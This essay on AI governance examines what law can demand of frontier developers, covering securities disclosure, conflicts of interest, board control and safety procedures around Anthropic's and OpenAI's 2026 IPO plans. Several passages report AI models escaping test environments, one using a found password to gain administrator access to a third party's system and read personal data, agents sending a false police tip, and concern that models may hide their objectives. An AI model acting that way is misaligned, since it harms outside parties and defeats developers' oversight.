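# What outside law can regulate in AI developers, and what it should leave to them: finances, conflicts of interest, compute, boards and safety decisions

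## The question: which parts of an AI developer are the law's business

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of such firms in the United States at five to ten. A statute needs a more precise definition. California's 2025 law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

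AI developers mostly decide for themselves how to test a model, when to release it and when to stop. An internal safety decision is a developer's judgement about whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release, or whether to restrict or withdraw it. In 2026 Anthropic found that its model Mythos could locate unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026), the company judged the model too dangerous for public release and gave it to a group of partner firms that it had picked itself, without notifying a regulator in advance. In September OpenAI held back a new model after it performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

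One proposal is that the law should regulate the conditions in which a developer judges safety, but leave the judgement itself to the developer. Those conditions are its finances, conflicts of interest, use of computing power and board structure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan come close to this view. They want legal duties to attach to the large developer as a company, often cover its procedures and activities, and focus less narrowly on the properties of its models. Some of their reasons concern dangers that inspecting a model would not reveal, such as the theft of a secret training method or a company quietly abolishing one of its own safeguards. But they take no stance on how strict the duties should be, so someone could accept their whole argument and still want a regulator with the power to block a release.

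### Who decides inside the company

Executives run the company and usually make the first decision about a release. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the executives. Shareholders own the company and normally elect the board. Safety staff run the tests and advise.

Real companies depart from this outline. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board. That majority is four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, so people who buy ordinary shares cannot outvote them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the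 filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so readers cannot tell from the organisation chart alone who has final control.

Safety staff have the weakest position. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and posted that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reported both accounts. Whichever is right, the staff who test a model depend for their jobs on people who want to release it.

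A decision process consists of who makes a safety decision, what evidence they use, what steps they follow and what record they keep. It is separate from the decision itself, since two companies can follow the same process and reach opposite answers, and a chief executive who releases a model on a hunch may turn out to be right.

### What law can do and what it should do

The proposal to regulate conditions and leave judgement alone raises two questions. The first is what law can regulate, which depends on competence (whether officials know enough), verifiability (whether an outsider can check) and legality (whether higher law permits the demand). The second is what law should leave alone even where it can act.

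A compulsory six-month wait between the end of training and release would be simple to enforce, since an inspector needs only two dates, but it might still be a bad rule. Hardly anyone would object to the aim of a rule that companies may release only safe models, but nobody can yet write the test that an inspector would apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that experts still dispute how to measure dangerous properties and which ones should cause alarm. Such properties probably arise during training, which is when they are hardest to establish. The public therefore relies on developers to investigate their own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan find this reliance disturbing and expect it to last for the foreseeable future. They also warn that if discovering a dangerous property brought a company under regulation, the company would have a reason not to look.

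California's SB 53 addresses a similar concern. It requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify whether it falls under the definitions.

One argument for leaving the judgement with the company is that regulators don't know enough to make it. That argument would no longer hold if independent testers learned to measure the dangerous properties well. Better testing would not undermine the argument that the company ought to hold the judgement anyway, because it moves faster or because officials would abuse the power. The case for the proposal is much weaker if it rests only on regulators' lack of knowledge.

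### Law, promises and company policy

External regulation means binding demands that legislatures, regulators or courts make on a developer. Courts are included because, as Khan stresses in *Slippery slop*, existing law already applies to developers. Product liability law covers defective goods, tort law covers negligence, and several judges have let suits against AI companies go forward.

A statute binds every company within its scope, and a company cannot repeal it. A voluntary commitment is a promise to others. One example is the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. Another is the pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take as long over training and deployment as safety requires, reported in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Breaking such a promise damages a company's reputation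 but seldom has other consequences, unless the promise misled someone protected by consumer or securities law. A company policy is a rule that the firm writes and can change itself. The important one here is the safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, claims that each of the three leading developers has, within two years, either weakened its safety promises or found ways around them. A statute can make a company's policy binding, as SB 53 does by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they wrote.

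### Five kinds of legal demand

Binding demands on a developer come in five kinds, and each reaches further into the organisation than the one before.

- To disclose a fact: the company must tell investors, officials or the public something true about itself, such as its revenue or a test result.
- To manage an interest: a person who takes part in a decision and stands to gain from it must declare the gain, give it up or stand aside.
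- To have a given structure: certain bodies must exist, with certain members and powers.
- To have and follow a procedure: certain steps must come before a decision, and someone must keep a record of them.
- To reach a given decision: the company must release, or must not release, or must withdraw.

An invented case shows the differences. A developer called Norwold has finished training a model. It plans to sell shares to the public in four weeks, and the new model is its main selling point to investors. One of its tests checks whether the model stays inside a closed network, and the model got out in three runs out of a hundred. The head of safety wants eight weeks to fix this. The head of product calls the test unrealistic, because customers will run the model under tighter controls. Either could be right. The bankers expect a lower share price if the release is delayed, and the chief executive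 owns 2% of the company.

Under a disclosure law, Norwold must report the failure but may decide what to do next. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the model, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk. If the network test is part of those assessments, Norwold must publish the result, but it could release the model the same afternoon. If Norwold shelves the model, it does not have to publish the result, because the duty applies only on release. Securities law might still require the company to tell investors if the failure is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would take it into account. Customers and investors may then react in ways that make a delay attractive, but these laws do not require one.

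A law on conflicts of interest would start with the 2% stake held by Norwold's chief executive, who might have to declare it to the board, leave the decision to others, or agree not to sell for some time. At Anthropic's listing in November 2026, the seven co-founders held about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They accepted limits on selling that last up to a year, while other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, The Tech Portal reported. A one-year bar removes most of the motive to prop up the price for a week but does little about the wish to own part of a more valuable company. The head of safety probably owns shares too, so a rule that excluded everyone with a stake might leave nobody in the room who understood the test,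 and whoever remained would still be free to release the model.

Suppose instead that the law prescribes a structure, namely a board committee whose members own no shares and can veto a release. Norwold must set up the committee and obey a veto, but the committee could approve the model after ten minutes' discussion. Unless another rule requires that the committee be shown test results, it may never hear of the three runs.

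A procedural law closes that gap. It could require Norwold to test the model, have named people review the results before release, and record their reasons. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. If Norwold's framework says that management will weigh all results, management can weigh this one and still release the model. But if the framework rules out release until the model passes every test, releasing it would be illegal, because Norwold has a legal duty to comply with its own framework.

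However, SB 53 allows Norwold to amend the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As written, the law would let Norwold soften its rule today, release the model tomorrow and publish its reasons two days after the share sale. Norwold would still have to publish the assessment results with the release, so outsiders could notice, but they would not yet have the explanation.

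Finally, a law might dictate the decision, by forbidding the release of any model that fails a containment test or by letting an official order Norwold to wait. Norwold would then choose only how to repair the model and whether to go to court. Whether the decision was right would depend on whether the legislator or official had judged the test correctly, and Norwold's own staff disagree about how to judge it.

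The US government has already made a demand of this last kind. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including its own staff. Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Officials had used a tool that Congress made for controlling exports to intervene in a release decision, and a rule about who could use the models led to their withdrawal. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks. OpenAI also limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A request isn't binding, so it is not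 external regulation in the strict sense, but a company that has just watched a rival receive an order may not feel free to refuse. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended through informal negotiation.

### Why "internal" does not mean "private"

A safety decision is internal because people inside the company make it, but a bad one may harm people outside. If Norwold's model gets out of a customer's network and disables a hospital's computers, it may harm patients who never bought Norwold's shares or agreed to its terms of service.

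Lesser harms of this sort have already happened. During tests in 2026, AI models hacked companies and broke into government websites, and Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. In the worst cases, compensation may not be available. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, defends that limit only if insurance, regulation or some other arrangement deals with the harm a firm does to others. No payment afterwards can make up for a catastrophe, so on this argument the law has to act beforehand.

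Company law gives outsiders limited protection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders.

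The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's argument for lighter regulation, that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Even if he is right about the trade, the decision is a matter of public concern because it is made on behalf of people who have no seat on his board. But this doesn't show which kind of demand the law should make. A duty to inform investors, for instance, would protect the people buying Norwold's shares, but it would help the hospital's patients only if the investors happened to care about the same risk.

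## Financial disclosure: what a developer must reveal about its money

The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from selling shares to the general public until it has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and the statement has taken effect. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts, owners, managers and risks. SEC staff read the drafts and send back questions to check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, but they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. Anthropic had to print on the cover of its prospectus that the SEC had neither approved the shares nor vouched for the document's accuracy.

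A company can go through much of this review in private. But it must publish its registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which executives pitch the shares to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, which gave it the option of going public later. It published its registration statement and drafts on 26 October and added its third-quarter accounts on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

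OpenAI also filed confidential draft paperwork for an IPO in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). It then delayed its plans, and in November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026). Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has not opened its accounts to the public, because its draft is confidential.

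### Materiality and liability

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) requires courts to weigh both the probability of the event and the size of its effect. A one-in-five chance of losing a customer who brings in half the revenue is probably material, while the certain loss of a tiny customer is not.

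A company must disclose what the SEC's forms and rules require, plus whatever else is needed to keep its statements from being misleading. It doesn't have to reveal every material fact as soon as it learns of it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. Suppose Norwold, the invented developer whose model escaped from a closed network in three of a hundred test runs, becomes publicly traded. It could stay silent about the escapes unless an SEC form or rule required it to disclose them. But if it told investors that its models stay inside customers' networks, leaving out the three runs could make that statement fraudulent.

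Liability is heaviest for the registration statement. Under section 11 of the 1933 Act, investors can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sell the shares, who can avoid liability only by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For later statements, Rule 10b-5 requires investors to prove intent or, in most courts, recklessness. Amodei's pledge on the day of the listing to take as long as safety requires therefore carries some legal risk that a private promise would not. The risk is probably small, because courts often dismiss claims over promises too vague for an investor to rely on.

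### What a private developer can keep to itself

Private companies must not defraud their investors either, but they can choose their investors and bind them to secrecy. A company that pays its staff in shares may have to give them financial statements once the amounts are large enough, but those statements don't go to the public. Federal law generally requires a company to report publicly once it has 2,000 holders of record, not counting employees who received their shares as pay. A developer can therefore grow very large without publishing accounts.

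The public record contains little about a private developer's finances. Anthropic's *Form 5500* (2025) is a public return on its staff pension plan, which any employer with such a plan may have to file, and it has no useful information about the cost of a training run. In June 2026, before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, Augment tried to reconstruct the company's finances in *Anthropic's S-1*, but had to rely on press reports, unaudited figures and contracts that others had disclosed. Augment warned that the revenue and profit figures then circulating for Anthropic and OpenAI might use different definitions and so might not be comparable.

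State safety law doesn't fill this gap. California's SB 53 applies to both private and listed developers, but the disclosures it requires are about catastrophic risk, such as how a developer assesses it. A private developer doesn't have to tell the public whether it is about to run out of cash.

### Certification and internal control

A listed company must also file annual and quarterly reports, and a shorter report within days of certain events, such as a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive. A pause in training is not one of those events. The SEC requires a prompt report of a material cybersecurity incident, but its definition covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. Norwold would therefore usually not have to file a prompt report if its model attacked someone else's systems, such as a hospital's.

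Congress added personal responsibility for executives in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's financial condition. They also state that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in internal control and any fraud by managers. A separate section makes a knowingly false certification a crime.

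Section 404 deals with internal control over financial reporting, the routine checks that guard a company's accounts against errors and theft. At an AI developer, one check might require a clerk to match a cloud provider's invoice against the contract and the usage log before a different person approves payment. Management must assess each year whether these controls work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give its own opinion. Newly listed companies get time to prepare, so under the usual rule Anthropic's first assessment is due with its second annual report, which would be the one for 2027.

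The executives must also maintain "disclosure controls", which are wider than the checks on the accounts and bring information to the people who decide what the company has to report. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges that included having no proper procedure for collecting and assessing employees' complaints of misconduct at work. The SEC did not need to show that Activision had misled investors about the complaints. By the same reasoning, a listed developer might be in breach if its safety staff had no way to reach the people drafting its reports, even if no test result had yet been left out. This procedural requirement covers how a developer handles safety information and leaves the resulting decision to the developer.

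### Revenue and losses

Anthropic's accounts show why a headline figure needs explaining. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which involved no cash payment. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to hand over, and the accounts record that rise as a loss. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion, and notes that it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

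The operating result is a better measure of the business because it leaves out the revaluation. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although revenue rose by 47% to $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion spent on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The spending on short-term contracts is more informative than the charge because it suggests that Anthropic needed more compute than it had reserved.

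### What Anthropic has promised to pay for compute

The prospectus first appeared with a blank table of contractual obligations, as had every confidential draft. Readers added up the contracts described elsewhere in the document and got different totals. The Wall Street Journal counted $475 billion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Reuters counted at least $518 billion over ten years, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026). Kahawatungu counted roughly $637 billion from the named suppliers, and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion.

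The November amendment gave an official total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts the obligations in the table at about $320 billion, while the larger total also includes contracts signed after 30 September. A further $150 billion to $175 billion may fall due under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which Anthropic left out of both figures. Defensible totals drawn from the same filing could therefore differ by a factor of three, depending on what is included.

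These commitments matter for safety because they affect what a delay costs. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, about as much as Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace, or roughly $8 billion every six weeks. In the first version of the prospectus, about 80% of the commitments either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to 24 Chasa. During a six-week delay, the company could still use the same computers to sell access to its existing models, so the $8 billion would not be wasted. But outsiders can now see that most of the money is due on schedule whatever the safety staff find. Before the filing, nobody outside the company could have made even this rough estimate. Some of the suppliers also own shares in Anthropic, and the totals don't show whether this creates conflicts of interest.

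### Safety facts in a document for investors

SEC rules require a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky. Anthropic spent about 94 pages on them. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company stated that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It also said that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could damage the work meant to catch it. Anthropic's ability to measure its models' alignment may decline as they get better at hiding their objectives.

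Such warnings do a company little harm and protect it against lawsuits, so their length is weak evidence of candour. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, Nolan notes, and *could pose* is a mild way to express that. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his own estimate at above 10% within the decade. The State of AI pointed out that the company would soon have to describe the same risk in a document signed by its officers and directors. Securities law did not require them to state a probability.

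Incidents are harder to cover with general language. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that warning that something could happen may mislead investors if it has already happened. A developer that warns that models could escape their test environments therefore has good reason to disclose that some have already done so.

Anthropic disclosed in its risk factors that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report carried by NDTV. It also described four models that had reached live outside systems during security tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had mistakenly left its environment connected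 to the internet. One model, working on a task it could not complete, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to a third party's system, and read an individual's personal data.

It is uncertain how much of this Anthropic disclosed because of the law. The report calls the test failures previously undisclosed, yet Anthropic had announced in July that its systems had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Some of the incidents may be the same, and the company might have published the rest anyway. But the prospectus put the incidents, the pause and their possible cost into one document for which directors and banks were liable, and Anthropic could not quietly revise it as it could a web page.

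Anthropic added in the November amendment that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Rijo reports. The threshold is dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, and no current model had crossed it. An investor would care because crossing it triggers further safety rules, which could slow the company down. The disclosure also informed the wider public, because Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always noticed past accelerations straight away and might miss future ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

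The first page of the prospectus describes the founders' and the trust's control, and a separate group of risk factors covers governance. Anthropic also warns in the risk factors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Such warnings give directors some protection when they choose caution, since a shareholder who complains about a delay bought the shares after reading that delays might happen.

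### Facts that matter to the public but not to investors

Suppose Norwold finds that its model creates a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion. Norwold is worth $100 billion, and its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is at most $10 million, or 0.01% of the company's value. A reasonable investor could ignore it. The test in *Basic v. Levinson* weighs an event's probability and size, but size here means the loss to the investment. Limited liability caps that loss however large the disaster, so the gap between what the public and the shareholders stand to lose is widest for catastrophes.

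Materiality concerns what matters to people as buyers of this company's shares, and a court would struggle to extend it to everything they care about as citizens. Investors are members of the public too, and someone who owns a bit of every large company would suffer from damage to the whole economy. Some investors do think this way, but that probably wouldn't make the finding material. News of it might still become material if it provoked a ban or drove customers away, but disclosure would then depend on how strongly outsiders would react to a risk they have not heard of.

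A legislature can avoid the problem by basing the duty on danger to the public. SB 53 does this by requiring large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, whether or not an investor would care. Financial disclosure cannot replace such a duty, and expanding materiality to cover every public danger would leave judges to decide case by case what the legislature could have written into the statute.

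### A figure for spending on safety

A law might instead require Norwold to publish what it spends on safety. Norwold reports $600 million. US accounting standards require companies to disclose their total spending on research and development, and newer rules will require them to split their main expenses into items such as pay and depreciation, but no standard defines safety. Norwold's figure might include the researchers who study whether models hide their aims and the guards who protect the weights. It might also include the filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers and the training that makes a model follow instructions. Norwold would pay for both anyway because customers want them. Without those two items, the figure might fall to $80 million.

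Norwold could honestly report either number if it explained how it had calculated it. A regulator could make such figures comparable by listing the activities that count, requiring the same method every year and having an auditor check the sums. But companies would then have a reason to relabel staff and projects to fit the list, and the figure would still measure spending rather than effectiveness. The test that caught Norwold's model escaping might have taken one engineer two days, while a department costing $100 million a year might have missed it.

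### Revenue as a test of who is covered

California's SB 53 uses revenue only to determine which developers owe its heavier duties, with a threshold of $500 million. It doesn't regulate how they earn or spend the money. The EU AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models and identifies the most capable ones mainly by training compute. It uses turnover to set the size of penalties, and providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

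Revenue is easier to verify than safety spending, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with $10 billion from investors and no customers could train a model as capable as Anthropic's and stay below California's revenue threshold. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so it can miss rapid growth. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. A developer that earned $400 million last year and grew at that rate would take in $5.6 billion this year, but the heavier duties would not begin until January.

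When a cloud company sells access to a model, the developer may record either the customer's full payment or only its own share, depending on who counts as the seller. That choice might put a small developer on either side of the $500 million threshold. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 revenue through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, according to 24 Chasa. Statutes should also define revenue as accountants do. Anthropic publicises a "run-rate", which National Law Review describes as usage fees over the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Because a run-rate projects a year's revenue from about one month, a law that used it could count a company as over the threshold after one good month, even if the company never earned that much in a year.

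New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same $500 million threshold. It also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement, identifying the company and its main owners, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act does not require accounts, compute contracts or a safety budget. The statement adds little for a listed company, because federal rules already make large shareholders public. It is more useful for a private developer such as OpenAI, but even then a list of owners may not show who controls the company. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock at the offer price, while the founders' controlling share carries no economic rights.

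### What the accounts cannot show about a safety judgement

If Norwold disclosed everything in this section, including the three escapes, investors would know what a delay would cost and who would bear the cost. They still wouldn't know whether the test was realistic, which is what the heads of safety and product disagree about. An auditor could confirm that Norwold delayed for eight weeks and how much revenue it lost, but couldn't tell from the ledgers whether the model needed eight weeks, needed two, or should never have gone on sale. Good results wouldn't show that the release was safe either, because even with a 1% chance of disaster, the accounts would record only sales 99 times out of 100.

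Share prices are no better a guide. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose. Investors may have welcomed the caution, taken the announcement as a sign that the next model would be very powerful, or bought for some unrelated reason. Whatever the reason, an outsider could not judge from the rise whether six weeks is long enough.

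## Conflicts of interest: whose judgement may be distorted, and by what

Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to exercise judgement and another interest that could distort that judgement. If the engineer who chooses Norwold's chip supplier owns shares in one of the bidders, she has a conflict even if she chooses the best chip.

"Conflict of interest" is narrower than everyday use suggests, and doesn't cover bias, corruption or ordinary business incentives. If Norwold's head of product has defended every release for ten years and tends to read failed tests as flukes, she is biased, and would be even if she had no financial stake in the company. If a customer secretly paid her to argue for a release, she would be corrupt, because she would have sold her judgement. Norwold's desire for revenue from its new model is an ordinary business incentive. Altman described a similar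 incentive when he said that going public could press OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover circumstances such as owning shares because outsiders can see these but can rarely prove how they affected someone's judgement. In medicine, researchers can detect an average effect by comparing many studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled earlier comparisons of drug and device studies and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. These averages can't identify which studies were biased, and some manufacturers may simply have sponsored trials of better products.

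Whether an interest conflicts with a duty also depends on whom the duty protects. Norwold's chief executive owns 2% of the company. That stake is no problem when he judges a release on behalf of the shareholders, since he gains when they gain. But it is a conflict when he judges the release on behalf of patients in a hospital that uses the model, because he profits from the sales while they bear part of the risk. Company law mostly defines conflicts from the shareholders' point of view.

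### Executives with outside investments

Sam Altman has invested in many companies, and some of them sell to OpenAI or would like to. The best known is Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal and The Information, puts his Helion stake at $4.1 billion or more. It also claims that at least ten companies in which he has large holdings have or are negotiating deals with OpenAI, and that he once wanted OpenAI to invest $500 million in Helion but gave up after colleagues objected. These are press allegations, but they show why people worry. If a deal with OpenAI raised Helion's value by a tenth, a stake of that size would gain about $410 million, even if OpenAI had overpaid.

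In April 2026 the Journal described Altman's efforts to get OpenAI to back companies in which he had invested, and two official letters followed. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) told Altman that it was investigating whether nonprofit money invested in startups artificially inflates their valuations, perhaps benefiting executives who own part of them. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports that the committee demanded that Altman testify by 22 May. But the Journal's own report, carried by Hindustan Times as *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, describes a request for governance documents and a briefing from a top executive, and Wieder, in the Los Angeles Times, also calls the letter a request for information.

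The other letter came from six Republican state attorneys general, who accused Altman of a history of self-dealing and asked the SEC to examine his conflicts before OpenAI sells shares to the public. According to The Decoder, they feared that pension funds and small investors would automatically acquire the stock through index funds. Neither letter contains a finding against him.

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his other companies. The Journal reported that Altman had stayed out of recent talks about a deal with Helion. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that Musk lost the lawsuit, but he had sued over OpenAI's move away from its charitable mission, so the result doesn't settle whether its dealings with Altman's companies were fair. Altman's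 critics have loyalties too, since Musk owns a competitor and the House committee's chairman had supported Musk's earlier work in government.

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and the attorneys general concluded from this that his fortune has "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's. Giving him shares would tie him more closely to OpenAI's investors, but it would also give him a larger personal stake in releasing its models, which could make him a less neutral judge of those releases.

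Musk runs several companies that may compete for the same engineers, chips and money. He leads both Tesla and SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Tesla shareholders sued him in 2024, alleging that he had set up xAI as a competitor and moved staff and Nvidia chips away from Tesla. Musk had already responded to the complaint about the chips by saying that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised similar concerns in a letter to Tesla's board that August. Neither the lawsuit nor the letter is proof of wrongdoing. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, which gave Tesla's shareholders a small part of any gain but meant that Musk led both the buyer and the seller.

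### Directors and votes on behalf of a charity

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's operating company, and most of the charity's directors also sit on the company's board. They must serve the charity's purpose in one role and balance that purpose against profit in the other. If the charity sold shares back to the company, the same people would be responsible for getting the highest price for the charity and the lowest for the company. A director can abstain from one of the two votes, but because most directors sit on both boards, too few may be left to decide.

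Two charities own Anthropic shares that they cannot vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies in the IPO filing's exhibits that give the votes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The charities keep the shares' economic value, but Amodei would decide how to vote them even if the charities wanted cash now and he wanted to keep building.

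### Investors who are also suppliers and competitors

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent it computers, sell its models to their own customers, and develop rival models.

| | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's stock after the listing | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Votes attached to that stock | none | none |
| Least that Anthropic must spend on their compute | $110 billion through 2036 | $114.5 billion through 2033 |

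Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports the ownership stakes, which come from an amendment to the filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports the spending minimums, which come from the October version. Amazon could own 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares, but it chose to keep a 12% cap on its ownership. Its 14.7% stake is already above 12%, so the cap is presumably based on a different share count, perhaps one that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic was marketing its shares at $70 to $78.

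Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, Hindustan Times reports. The share was about 44% for the first nine months of 2026, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. The cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimated the 2025 fee at about 16 cents per dollar of sales.

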